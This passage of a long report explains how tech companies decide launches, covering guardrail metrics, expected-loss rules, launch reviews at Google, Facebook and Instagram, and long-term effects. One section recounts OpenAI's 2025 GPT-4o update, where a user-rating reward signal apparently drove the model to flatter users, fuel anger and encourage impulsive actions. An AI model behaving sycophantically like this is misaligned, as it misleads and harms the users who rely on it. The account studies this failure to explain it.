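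Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the rule 100,000 times per setting, with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other tests. When the metrics were independent, a change that was a real improvement passed the rule only 26% of the time without any correction. Dividing α by the number of tests raised this to 32%, and Spotify's full correction, which includes larger samples, raised it to 86%. Passing all the guardrails is harder when they are independent. When they rose and fell almost together, a good change passed all five 77% of the time even without a correction. Real metrics probably fall between these two cases, so Spotify's method often requires more users than necessary. The company accepts this because its staff can understand the method and plan tests with it.

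Schultzberg and colleagues report that teams hesitate to declare a guardrail metric that would require many more users in the test, but may still look at it when deciding. The metric then affects the decision, though no one has calculated how often it will lead to a wrong one. Metrics on the watch list need no margin and add much less to the size of a test, but provide weaker protection.

### Neutral launches and small losses

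Companies also make many changes that aren't meant to improve any user metric. Engineers move code to a new system, update a software library or cut the computing power a model uses, and hope users won't notice. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls these neutral launches and says they make up a growing share of experiments as changes become cheaper to build. Most testing platforms approve one if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero, meaning the test found no significant harm.

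A guardrail metric may show no statistically significant loss only because the test was too small. If the standard error is 1% of the metric, a change can show a 1.9% loss and still pass. If the standard error is 0.1%, a 0.2% loss is enough to block it. So a team that wants approval has a better chance with a small, noisy test than with a large, precise one. Non-inferiority tests would solve this problem, but Alcain and colleagues at Meta say teams often abandon them because they need so many users.

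Losses too small for a test to detect reliably can add up over many launches. If a hundred launches each reduce a metric by 0.05%, the metric falls by about 4.9% in total (0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951). For comparison, Airbnb's 250 search tests produced a total gain of 6%. With 160,000 users per group, as in the earlier example, about 3% of these launches would show a statistically significant fall, barely more than the 2.5% expected for launches with no effect. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a 0.05% loss reliably would take 64 million users per group.

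Alcain and colleagues propose that platforms calculate how much a launch can be expected to cost. Let θ be its true effect on a metric. A negative θ counts as a loss of that size, and a positive θ counts as no loss, so a possible gain can't offset a possible harm. The expected loss is:

expected loss = probability that θ is negative × average size of the loss if it is

To calculate it, they treat θ as normally distributed around the estimate m, with the standard error s as its standard deviation. This amounts to assuming that, before the test, every effect size was equally plausible. Averaging the losses over the negative part of the bell curve gives:

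expected loss = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. A platform can compute both from the estimates and intervals it already reports. If the expected loss exceeds an upper threshold, the platform blocks the launch. If it lies between a lower threshold and the upper one, people review the case. At Meta, the thresholds that matched the judgement of its specialists were 1% and 0.3%. This table applies them to four invented results:

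| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Interval rule | Expected loss | Expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | −0.20% to 0.20% | Launch | 0.04% | Launch |
| 0 | 1% | −1.96% to 1.96% | Launch | 0.40% | Review |
| −1% | 1% | −2.96% to 0.96% | Launch | 1.08% | Block |
| −0.25% | 0.1% | −0.45% to −0.05% | Block | 0.25% | Launch |

The second launch needs a review only because its test was noisy, so the team has reason to collect more data. The fourth launch almost certainly does some harm, but less than the company has said it will accept for this kind of change.

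The evidence for the method is thin. Alcain and colleagues applied it to 17 past experiments at Meta, of which an expert committee had launched 14 and blocked three. With the upper threshold at 1%, the rule reproduced all 17 decisions, but the researchers had chosen the threshold to fit those decisions. When they left out each experiment in turn and set the threshold using the others, the rule matched all 14 launches and two of the three blocks. A simpler rule, which blocked a launch if the probability of harm exceeded 80%, did just as well. The two rules differ mainly when some tests are much noisier than others, and the standard errors in this group varied by less than a factor of two. The case for expected loss therefore depends on the mathematics and on how useful the measure is to reviewers, who can weigh a loss of 0.4% against the money a migration would save.

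A central review board has to set the formula's thresholds and decide whether to ignore losses up to some margin. When a launch affects several metrics, the board can judge it by the worst one, which Alcain and colleagues suggest for metrics such as server errors, or by a weighted sum, which again requires exchange rates. They also want the board to calibrate the formula against the effects of past launches, partly so that teams can't pass by understating their uncertainty. The recommender described in *AgentX* (2026) has similar tiers. It blocks changes that cause severe harm, refers moderate harm to people and only monitors the remaining metrics.

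None of these rules limits the total loss from many launches. With Meta's thresholds, a launch that causes a true loss of 0.05% would normally pass, and a bigger test would only confirm that the loss is below the limit. Luck makes the problem worse, since a team can keep revising a harmful change until one version happens to pass. Alcain and colleagues suggest correcting for this luck by shrinking the estimates, as companies do for winning tests. To control the small real losses, a board would have to set much lower thresholds or track their total.

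### Automatic stops

A faulty change can do a lot of damage before a two-week test ends, so large companies also check for severe harm from the start. Airbnb's Safe Deploys system first shows a change to a small share of users, then increases the share in stages. During the first 24 hours, it repeatedly recalculates the metrics and automatically shuts the experiment down if a metric has fallen by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less (Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*). After the first day, engineers rely on slower, more complete calculations.

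Nearly a quarter of Airbnb's teams had previously increased the share by hand, checking graphs at each stage, and often missed serious losses. Within a year of becoming the default, the automatic system handled over 85% of experiment starts, and Lin and colleagues credit it with preventing dozens of incidents. They mention false alarms as an obstacle to adoption but don't report how many sound experiments the system stopped by mistake. The 20% threshold is far above the effect of an ordinary ranking change, so this kind of automatic stop can catch a broken booking button but won't end the test of a ranking model that makes results slightly worse.

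Repeated checks don't raise the rate of false wins if the team uses them only to stop a test for harm. Kohavi recommends treating each experiment as two one-sided tests. The team checks for harm several times, perhaps three times on the first day, and corrects for the repeated checks. It checks for success only once, at the planned end, to keep as much power as possible for detecting an improvement.

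### Comparing decision rules by their results

A company can choose among many plausible decision rules, with different success metrics, significance thresholds and guardrails. Netflix compares rules by their cumulative returns. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the north star metric would have gained in total if the company had applied a given rule to every experiment in a past set.

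Simply adding up the measured gains of the versions that a rule picks would bring back the winner's curse, and it would also favour the wrong metrics. Suppose a rule launches every change with a measured gain in some proxy metric, such as clicks. If the true effects follow bell curves centred on zero, the average true gain in the north star metric is proportional to:

c / √(v + e)

Here c is the covariance between the true effects on the two metrics, meaning how far they rise and fall together. The variance of the true effects on the proxy is v, and e is the variance of the noise in measuring them. If analysts use the same data to pick the winners and to measure their gains, they get a figure proportional to:

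(c + k) / √(v + e)

The extra term k is the covariance between the noise in the two measurements. Keen users click more and keep their subscriptions longer. If chance puts a few more of them in the treatment group, clicks and retention both appear to rise, even if the change only added clickbait. The naive figure can therefore make clicks look like a good success metric when c is close to zero. Adding more experiments doesn't help, because k depends on the number of users in each one.

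Chou and colleagues remove k by splitting the users of each experiment into several random parts. They apply the rule to all parts but one, see which version it picks, and measure that version's north star result on the part they left out. They repeat this for every part and average the results. The estimate is slightly too low, since the rule has less data than it would in practice, but using more parts reduces the error.

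Chou and colleagues applied the method to 123 past Netflix tests that aimed to increase engagement, including tests of recommendation algorithms. The existing rule launched the version with the largest significant gain in the company's current proxy metric. A second rule did the same with a new proxy. A third launched the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided that either proxy had improved significantly. The third rule performed far better than the second in the naive calculation, but after the data were split, the two performed about equally well and both beat the existing rule. The researchers estimated that the third rule would have increased the total gain by about 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

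The p-values for that improvement were between 0.07 and 0.09, so it was not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Chou and colleagues considered the evidence good enough because the possible gain was large and switching would take little effort. They had also tried several other rules that they left out of the paper, and the best of several rules may come out ahead by chance. The calculation also assumes that launching one change doesn't alter the effects of others.

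Other companies with enough past experiments could use the same method to estimate which p-value threshold would have earned them more. A stricter threshold rejects more useful changes with small effects. Chou and colleagues cite research suggesting that a company whose ideas occasionally produce very large gains should run many small tests and launch on weaker evidence, while one that loses a lot from each false positive should be stricter.

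## Launch review: how people decide what ships

The people in a launch review can stop a change that passed every test or launch one that failed some. Google has described its review publicly. Most of what outsiders know about reviews elsewhere comes from leaked documents, court testimony and OpenAI's account of a launch that went wrong.

### How Google Search does it

Google's reviewers see evidence from outside raters and from live tests. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes the raters' work. Google samples perhaps a few hundred queries and shows raters two results pages for each, one from the current system and one from the proposed version. The raters judge every page listed, following guidelines more than 160 pages long. For the query "carrot cake recipe", a rater might check how easy the instructions are to follow and whether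 the author has any cooking credentials. In 2020 Google had more than 10,000 raters worldwide. Google uses their combined ratings to judge how well its system, or a proposed version of it, is working, not to move individual pages up or down.

Raters can notice things that users miss. In the logs, a person who reads false medical advice and leaves satisfied looks the same as a person who got a correct answer. A rater who looks up the author's reputation may catch the error. But raters didn't type the queries, so they have to guess what the searcher wanted.

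Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes side-by-side experiments in which raters say which of two sets of results they prefer and why. Google's live tests usually start with 0.1% of people. They track many metrics, including clicks, the number of queries, abandoned queries and the time until a click. People have to interpret these numbers because a rise in queries can be a bad sign, as it was at Bing.

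Experienced engineers and search analysts, along with legal and privacy experts, then review the data and decide whether to launch. Google says it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people.

Google has published counts of its tests and launches for several years. The 2016 figures in the table come from Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, the 2019 figures from Sullivan, and the 2023 figures from Google's own page.

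| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests with raters | 130,336 | 383,605 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments with raters | 18,015 | 62,937 | 124,942 |
| Live traffic experiments | 9,800 | over 17,000 | 16,871 |
| Launches | 1,653 | over 3,600 | 4,781 |

Google says it ran "over 700,000 experiments" in 2023, but only about 2% of the tests in the table used live traffic. Google launched about 19 changes per working day, and reviewers also had to consider any changes they turned down. Unless many groups of reviewers worked in parallel, most launches can't have received much discussion.

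Launches rose by about a third between 2019 and 2023, while the number of live experiments hardly changed. There were 17 launches for every 100 live experiments in 2016 and 28 in 2023. This ratio is not a pass rate, because one change may go through several live experiments. It may have risen because raters now weed out more weak ideas before the live test, because more of the launches are minor, or because reviewers have become easier to satisfy, but the counts are not enough to tell which.

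The 2023 counts appear to be Google's latest. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* reports that outside researchers obtained a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, more than 800 of which were active in June 2025. The list is a snapshot, so its figures can't be compared with the annual totals.

The results reviewers see depend on earlier choices about how to test. Edward Fox, an expert witness for Google in the antitrust case over Google Search, testified that Google had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments with mobile results, according to slides published by the US Department of Justice (2023). The ratings could therefore miss a problem that appeared only on desktop computers. The slides also quote a 2020 document about two ways of comparing Google with Bing. One method gave Bing no information about the user's location, which made Google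 look much better. The other gave both search engines the location but showed maps and listings only for Bing. A reviewer who saw only one of these results could have misjudged which search engine was better.

### Who can block a launch

Google doesn't say what happens when its reviewers disagree, but more is known about Facebook. In the years after the 2016 US election, Facebook put ranking changes meant to reduce harmful content through an especially demanding review, which employees called "Eat Your Veggies". Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, report that every significant change of this kind needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. If the reviewers couldn't agree, they wrote up their different views and sent them to the chief executive, Mark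 Zuckerberg. An objection from the policy or communications staff alone could end a project.

A project called Sparing Sharing was meant to reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive Facebook accounts disproportionately favoured. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had more influence on Facebook's ranking than someone who reacted to 15. Some of the most active accounts were in use for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, and other executives objected that the project would also hold back legitimate enthusiasts. People familiar with the discussion said Kaplan gave the example of a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example, but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead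 but cut the weighting by 80%.

Facebook could have used its own data to estimate how many legitimate publishers would lose reach, which was the factual part of the objection. An A/B test couldn't have settled the other part, whether it is fair to limit the influence of very active users.

Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the review process, said it was introduced partly because engineers used to working independently might let their politics influence the platform. Rosen (2020), a Facebook vice president, defended the process in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, a reply to the article, as a rigorous check on new products. Rosen said the company had introduced it because critics complained that technology firms did too little to anticipate unintended uses. Lawyers and policy staff can spot risks that never show up in a two-week test, but they also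 bring their own priorities. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the team behind Sparing Sharing, said executives focused narrowly on American politics. He acknowledged that changes like this one affected conservatives more in the United States, but said the opposite was true in other countries.

Outsiders often can't tell why a company stopped a project. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a proposed feature that would have told users when they had interacted with false news. Two people familiar with the discussions said policy executives vetoed it because it would have sent more notifications to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, said the feature had worked less well than hoped and denied that political concerns had stopped it.

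### The GPT-4o update: a harm nobody measured

A harmful change can pass a launch review because nobody measured the harm, or because reviewers saw it and decided that other things mattered more. These two failures need different remedies, since a new metric helps only if reviewers lacked the information. The clearest example of an unmeasured harm comes from OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

OpenAI steers ChatGPT in much the same way as a ranking team steers a feed, although ChatGPT writes answers instead of ordering posts. Training makes the model more likely to give responses that score highly on a set of reward signals. Engineers choose the signals and their weights, much as Instagram's engineers choose the weights in the value model. They then judge the trained model by offline evaluations, an A/B test and a review. Search companies use similar methods for their chatbots. Search Engine Roundtable's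 *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* (2025) shows Google asking users of its search chatbot to choose between two answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the checks that a new version had to go through:

- Offline evaluations scored it on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff talked with it at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check".
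- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- A small share of users tried it in an A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage.

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them whether or not they are right). People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded sycophancy.

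*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the version it launched. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version called HH internally did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Its offline evaluations also looked good.

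The objections came from people who had talked with the model. OpenAI says some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The newspaper reports a clearer warning from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone and found HH too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had even created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. These accounts may refer to different people or different stages of testing. In both, the company gave good numbers more weight than the judgement of experienced staff.

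OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also caused more serious problems by fuelling anger, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with every conversation, because this was quick to do. On Monday they started to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

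The A/B test lacked a metric that would get worse when the model flattered people. A larger test wouldn't have prevented the launch, because the users in the test did prefer HH, and more of them would only have made the estimate more precise. OpenAI could have had such a metric, since its published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were working on related problems. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. But OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no such evaluation, so no measurement supported the testers' doubts.

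OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its procedure. It said it would treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and problems with personality as reasons to block a launch, even if they can't be measured perfectly and the A/B test looks good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing and an optional early test phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It didn't say how serious a tester's doubt must be, or how many testers must share it, to stop a launch. If any doubt were enough, the company would also block good updates, since testers can dislike a change just because it is unfamiliar.

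OpenAI rolled back to a version with a known harm. The company chose GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Reviewers who can block a launch over a model's behaviour therefore still work under pressure to raise use.

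### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests and the reshare fix

In 2020 Facebook measured a harm that its ordinary metrics missed. It asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Roose and colleagues report that users were more likely to rate a post "bad" if it had a wide reach. Engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate "bad" and ranked those posts lower in the feed.

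The first version reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, as intended. But people also opened Facebook less often, which reduced sessions, a metric that executives watched closely. An internal summary said the results were good except for the drop in sessions, which had led the team to try something else. The second version covered more posts but demoted each one less strongly. It left more objectionable content in people's feeds than the first had, but it didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

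A rule that covers more posts can remove fewer views. Suppose each post gets 1,000 views. If the system halves the views of the 100 worst posts, it removes 50,000 views. If it instead cuts the views of the 300 worst posts by 10%, it removes only 30,000, and the 100 worst keep 90% of their views.

The team thus treated sessions as a guardrail metric and looked for the largest reduction in harmful posts that wouldn't lower sessions. The published account omits how far sessions fell and how many harmful views the first version removed, so an outsider can't tell whether that version was the better choice. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over such decisions.

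Zuckerberg had applied a similar condition to a different proposal a few months earlier. In 2018 Facebook had reorganised its feed around a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, which gave a like one point, a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. Under another part of the ranking, called "downstream MSI", a post rose in someone's feed if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook's researchers found that false, toxic and violent content was unusually common among reshared posts.

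Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that weakening the downstream term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content in early tests. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo to colleagues, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

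That condition was very hard to meet. MSI awarded points for reshares and comments, and the downstream term promoted posts likely to get them. Removing the term would probably lower MSI even if people were just as satisfied with their feeds, because the fix was meant to reduce resharing. Stepanov's account of the meeting also gave no margin for what counted as a "material" loss, whereas a non-inferiority test would have one.

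Facebook didn't regard the decision as permanent. In August 2021, more than a year after the meeting with Zuckerberg, it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said the company had concluded that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

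### Instagram's "Take a Break" default

Companies review other product changes by the same metrics as ranking changes. One example is Instagram's Take a Break feature, which suggests that people pause after using the app for a set time. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified about the feature in August 2026, the day before Meta ended the trial by settling for $17 billion. Volichenko had worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023. When Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021, users had to switch it on themselves.

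Few teenagers used the reminder. Volichenko put the figure at roughly two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users, according to Stanciuc's *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (2026). An internal document shown in court put it at 1.8%, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The figures may use different definitions or dates, but by either one, at least 98% of teenagers did not use it.

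Volichenko's team wanted Instagram to turn on a reminder to stop scrolling automatically for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use a feature that is already on. Leaders refused. Volichenko testified that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). The core metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's products, so the reminder would lower them if it worked.

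Volichenko also said employees feared that a default safety feature would cause large declines in the metrics, which several levels of leaders would then have to explain to their superiors. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, leaders also refused to turn on Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, by default for younger teenagers. As described in court, these refusals seem to have been based on an expected loss. Meta could have measured that loss by running a test on a small share of teenagers, and could have surveyed the same teenagers about whether the reminder helped them.

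Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied that the company had stalled. "Most teens didn't want it," he testified, but he said Instagram had decided to go ahead anyway (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Instagram made Take a Break the default for teenagers in September 2024, which in his view made the earlier low use irrelevant. He also said that Take a Break was one of many safety features and that none could solve the problem alone. A lawyer for the states pointed out that the default came only after they had sued Meta in 2023.

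The low use is weak evidence that teenagers didn't want the feature, because some may not have known about it. Volichenko said that the setting for Quiet Mode was hard to find. Meta later said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the default restrictions of its Teen Accounts, but this is weak evidence that they want the restrictions, because they need a parent's permission to loosen them. Neither figure shows what teenagers would choose if both options were equally easy.

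### The companies' case for trade-offs

Companies argue that trade-offs between metrics are unavoidable and best discussed openly in a review. Backstrom said any ranking algorithm risks promoting some content that is objectionable or harmful to some users. If so, a rule against launching anything with a harmful side effect would stop nearly every change, including changes that reduce other harms. Osborne said almost every product decision involved tensions, and that Facebook had a company-wide framework for dealing with them. If reviewers see the numbers for both safety and usage, they can at least compare proposals and ask for a version that does better on both.

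Engagement metrics can also be evidence of what people value. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. A model that predicts which posts are bad for the world will make mistakes, and a fall in sessions may mean it is hiding posts people had good reason to want. Companies sometimes accept lower engagement. When Zuckerberg announced Facebook's 2018 feed change, he said he expected time spent to drop, and it did. But the company had another motive, since internal documents show it was worried about a decline in comments and other activity.

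The argument is sound, but it doesn't settle how much of one outcome a company should give up for another. Suppose version A of a ranking change cuts views of harmful posts by 20% and sessions by 0.2%, while version B cuts harmful views by 5% and leaves sessions unchanged. Given these same results, a company that forbids any loss of sessions will choose B, while one that requires a cut in harmful views of at least 15% and then maximizes sessions will choose A. Amazon's email team faced a similar choice and put a price on each unsubscribe, but the published accounts of Facebook's decisions mention no price for a harmful view.

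Amazon also had a commercial reason to get its price right, because it would lose the sales itself. A fall in sessions directly hurts a social media company, but much of the harm from a false or hateful post falls on other people. The company's reviewers can therefore weigh the metrics carefully and still give too little weight to that harm.

Mainly people inside the companies could see these trade-offs. In a 2021 blog post announcing Take a Break, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of the teenagers who switched it on in early tests had kept it on. In court, he confirmed that Meta had never told the public how few had switched it on.

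## Long-term effects and how companies estimate them

Platforms track their main business goals by the quarter or the year, but most of their tests end within weeks. A ranking change can take longer than that to affect how often people come back. At the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues documented, specialists said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, the share reached after t days is:

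share of final effect = 1 − 0.5^(t/30)

This gives 15% of the full effect after seven days, 28% after two weeks and 75% after two months. A metric averaged over the first week would show only about 8%, because almost nothing has changed in the first few days. By the usual rule for sample sizes, a team needs about 45 times as many users to detect 15% of an effect as to detect all of it. A change with a large long-term effect can therefore look neutral in a one-week test.

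Other effects shrink over time. When Pinterest added badges to prompt people to open its app, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. By contrast, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes a loss that grew during a 2018 Facebook experiment with a partly chronological feed. Time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended, so the ten-day figure underestimated the loss.

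### How Google measured what users had learned

People who see many poor ads on a search page may learn to ignore ads. Google calls this "ads blindness" and the opposite, a growing willingness to click on ads, "ads sightedness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why Google couldn't measure these learned changes just by running a test for longer. If a page shows more ads, clicks on ads change at once because there is more to click on. The learned change is much smaller and builds up over months. During those months, the season or an update to another part of the system can alter the immediate effect by more than the learned change.

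Google first estimated long-term effects by adding a post-period to its experiments. One group saw the new version for months while the other saw the old one, and then, in the post-period, both groups saw the same version. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had experienced before. This gave reliable results, but only after the treatment had ended.

To follow learning as it happened, Google added another group. Each day it drew a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. The comparison was then:

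learned effect on day t = click rate of long-exposed users − click rate of one-day users

Both groups see the same version on day t, so seasons and system updates affect them equally. They differ only in whether they have seen the new version for months or just that day.

Google used this design to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at the same speed for all ten changes. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the full paper, found that whether willingness rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to. The learned effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users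 and the business, although a short test might have suggested that showing more ads would earn more money.

Google also built models to predict the learned effect from ad quality, so that it could account for learning without running a new long study each time. Each study took about three months and supplied one data point, so even Google had very little data for building these models. The models predicted the effects of many changes to the ads system but did worse with changes to page design.

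*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a method that needs no extra groups and that Microsoft has used in many experiments. Analysts track how the treatment effect changes during an ordinary test and extrapolate the trend. However, they can mistake a seasonal change in the effect for learning, an error that Google's design avoids.

### Pandora's 21-month test

The internet radio service Pandora tested how listeners responded to different numbers of ads between songs. The test is a rare public record of how slowly users can respond to a small, persistent annoyance, although it didn't involve a ranking change. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, analyzed almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora assigned nine groups to three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A large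 control group kept the usual schedule. Because advertisers didn't fill every slot, the group assigned the most ads heard only 84% more per hour than the group assigned the fewest.

A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first months and 0.07% by the end. The effect grew for a year and settled after 12 to 15 months, so a test of a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three. Once it had settled, one extra ad per hour lowered total listening by 2.1%.

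Only about 18% of that fall came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or not at all. A team that measured only the length of each visit would have missed most of the fall, however long it ran the test.

Outcomes also settle at different speeds, so no single test length suits every metric a company cares about. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, listening took over a year to stabilize, as it had before, but paid subscriptions took less than six months, according to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*.

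### Effects that change sign

An effect that merely grows or shrinks may still lead to the right launch decision. It is worse if a change looks good at first and later does harm, or the reverse. The best-known cases involve the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | After one month, about 0.4% more posts viewed | After two years, lower overall activity |
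| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, 0.5% less watch time | After three months, more watch time than in a holdout |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | At first, less time spent | After a year, more time spent |
| Bing showed deliberately worse search results | For three days, more sessions per user | After almost two weeks, significantly fewer sessions |

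Facebook called its group the "minimal integrity holdout". Most of the early rise came from switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. People clicked on more of this material once it ranked higher, but eventually used Facebook less. The YouTube demotion showed the opposite pattern. A team that judged it after three weeks would have seen a loss and might have dropped it.

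These two accounts lack detail. Facebook's one-month figure comes from a leaked internal document, its two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and the YouTube figures from an executive quoted in a 2017 book. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* collects these results without margins of error and doesn't give the size of Facebook's two-year decline.

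The Bing experiment is much better documented. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, enrolled 2.2 million users for 47 days in early 2011 and gave about half of them results from an older, weaker ranking model. Someone who searched for "yahoo email" might find the Yahoo home page at the top, followed by two barely relevant pages. Sessions per user rose a little for three days and then gradually declined. Over the whole experiment, users with the worse results were active on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 in the control group, a small but statistically significant drop of 0.3%.

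Other metrics had shown the problem on the first day. People with the worse results entered more distinct queries per session (3.66 instead of 3.57), and fewer of their searches ended with a click on a page where they stayed for at least 30 seconds. So the team could have detected the harm without waiting two weeks if it had interpreted the extra searching as a bad sign.

### How common are reversals?

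Most specialists at the workshop thought that reversals were rare and that the literature exaggerates them because they make better stories. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result in one direction had later become a significant result in the other. The Bing experiment doesn't contradict this, because the early rise in sessions never reached significance.

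The most systematic evidence comes from 200 Netflix tests of personalization algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with a control. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of data to predict the average outcome over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual outcome. Both led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference) in about 95% of cases. In these tests, relying on the 14-day prediction would not have led Netflix to launch any version that was significantly harmful over 63 days.

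The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the versions had no significant effect at 63 days, so declaring every version inconclusive would have been right 79% of the time. The two-week prediction identified 65% of the versions that were significant wins at 63 days. Of the versions it predicted would be wins, 79% were. Some of the agreement also arises because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

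Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are still the better choice. If short tests find 65% of the wins, a team needs about 54% more tests to find the same number of wins, and tests a quarter as long could make room for up to four times as many tests. This works only if the team has enough good ideas for the extra tests. They also treat two months as the long term, but at Pandora most of the effect appeared after that.

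Teams usually end a test early if the result is very good or very bad, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Clearly harmful changes rarely run for months, so companies know much less about the long-term effects of those changes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that systematic public evidence on this question is scarce. Published reversals probably overstate how often reversals happen, but the long-running experiments that might show the true rate are also a selected group.

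Reversals may be rare overall, but the specialists named three kinds of change where they are more likely: changes to content quality or relevance signals, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. Ranking teams have particular reason to worry because they adjust quality and relevance signals all the time.

### When the ranking model learns from the experiment

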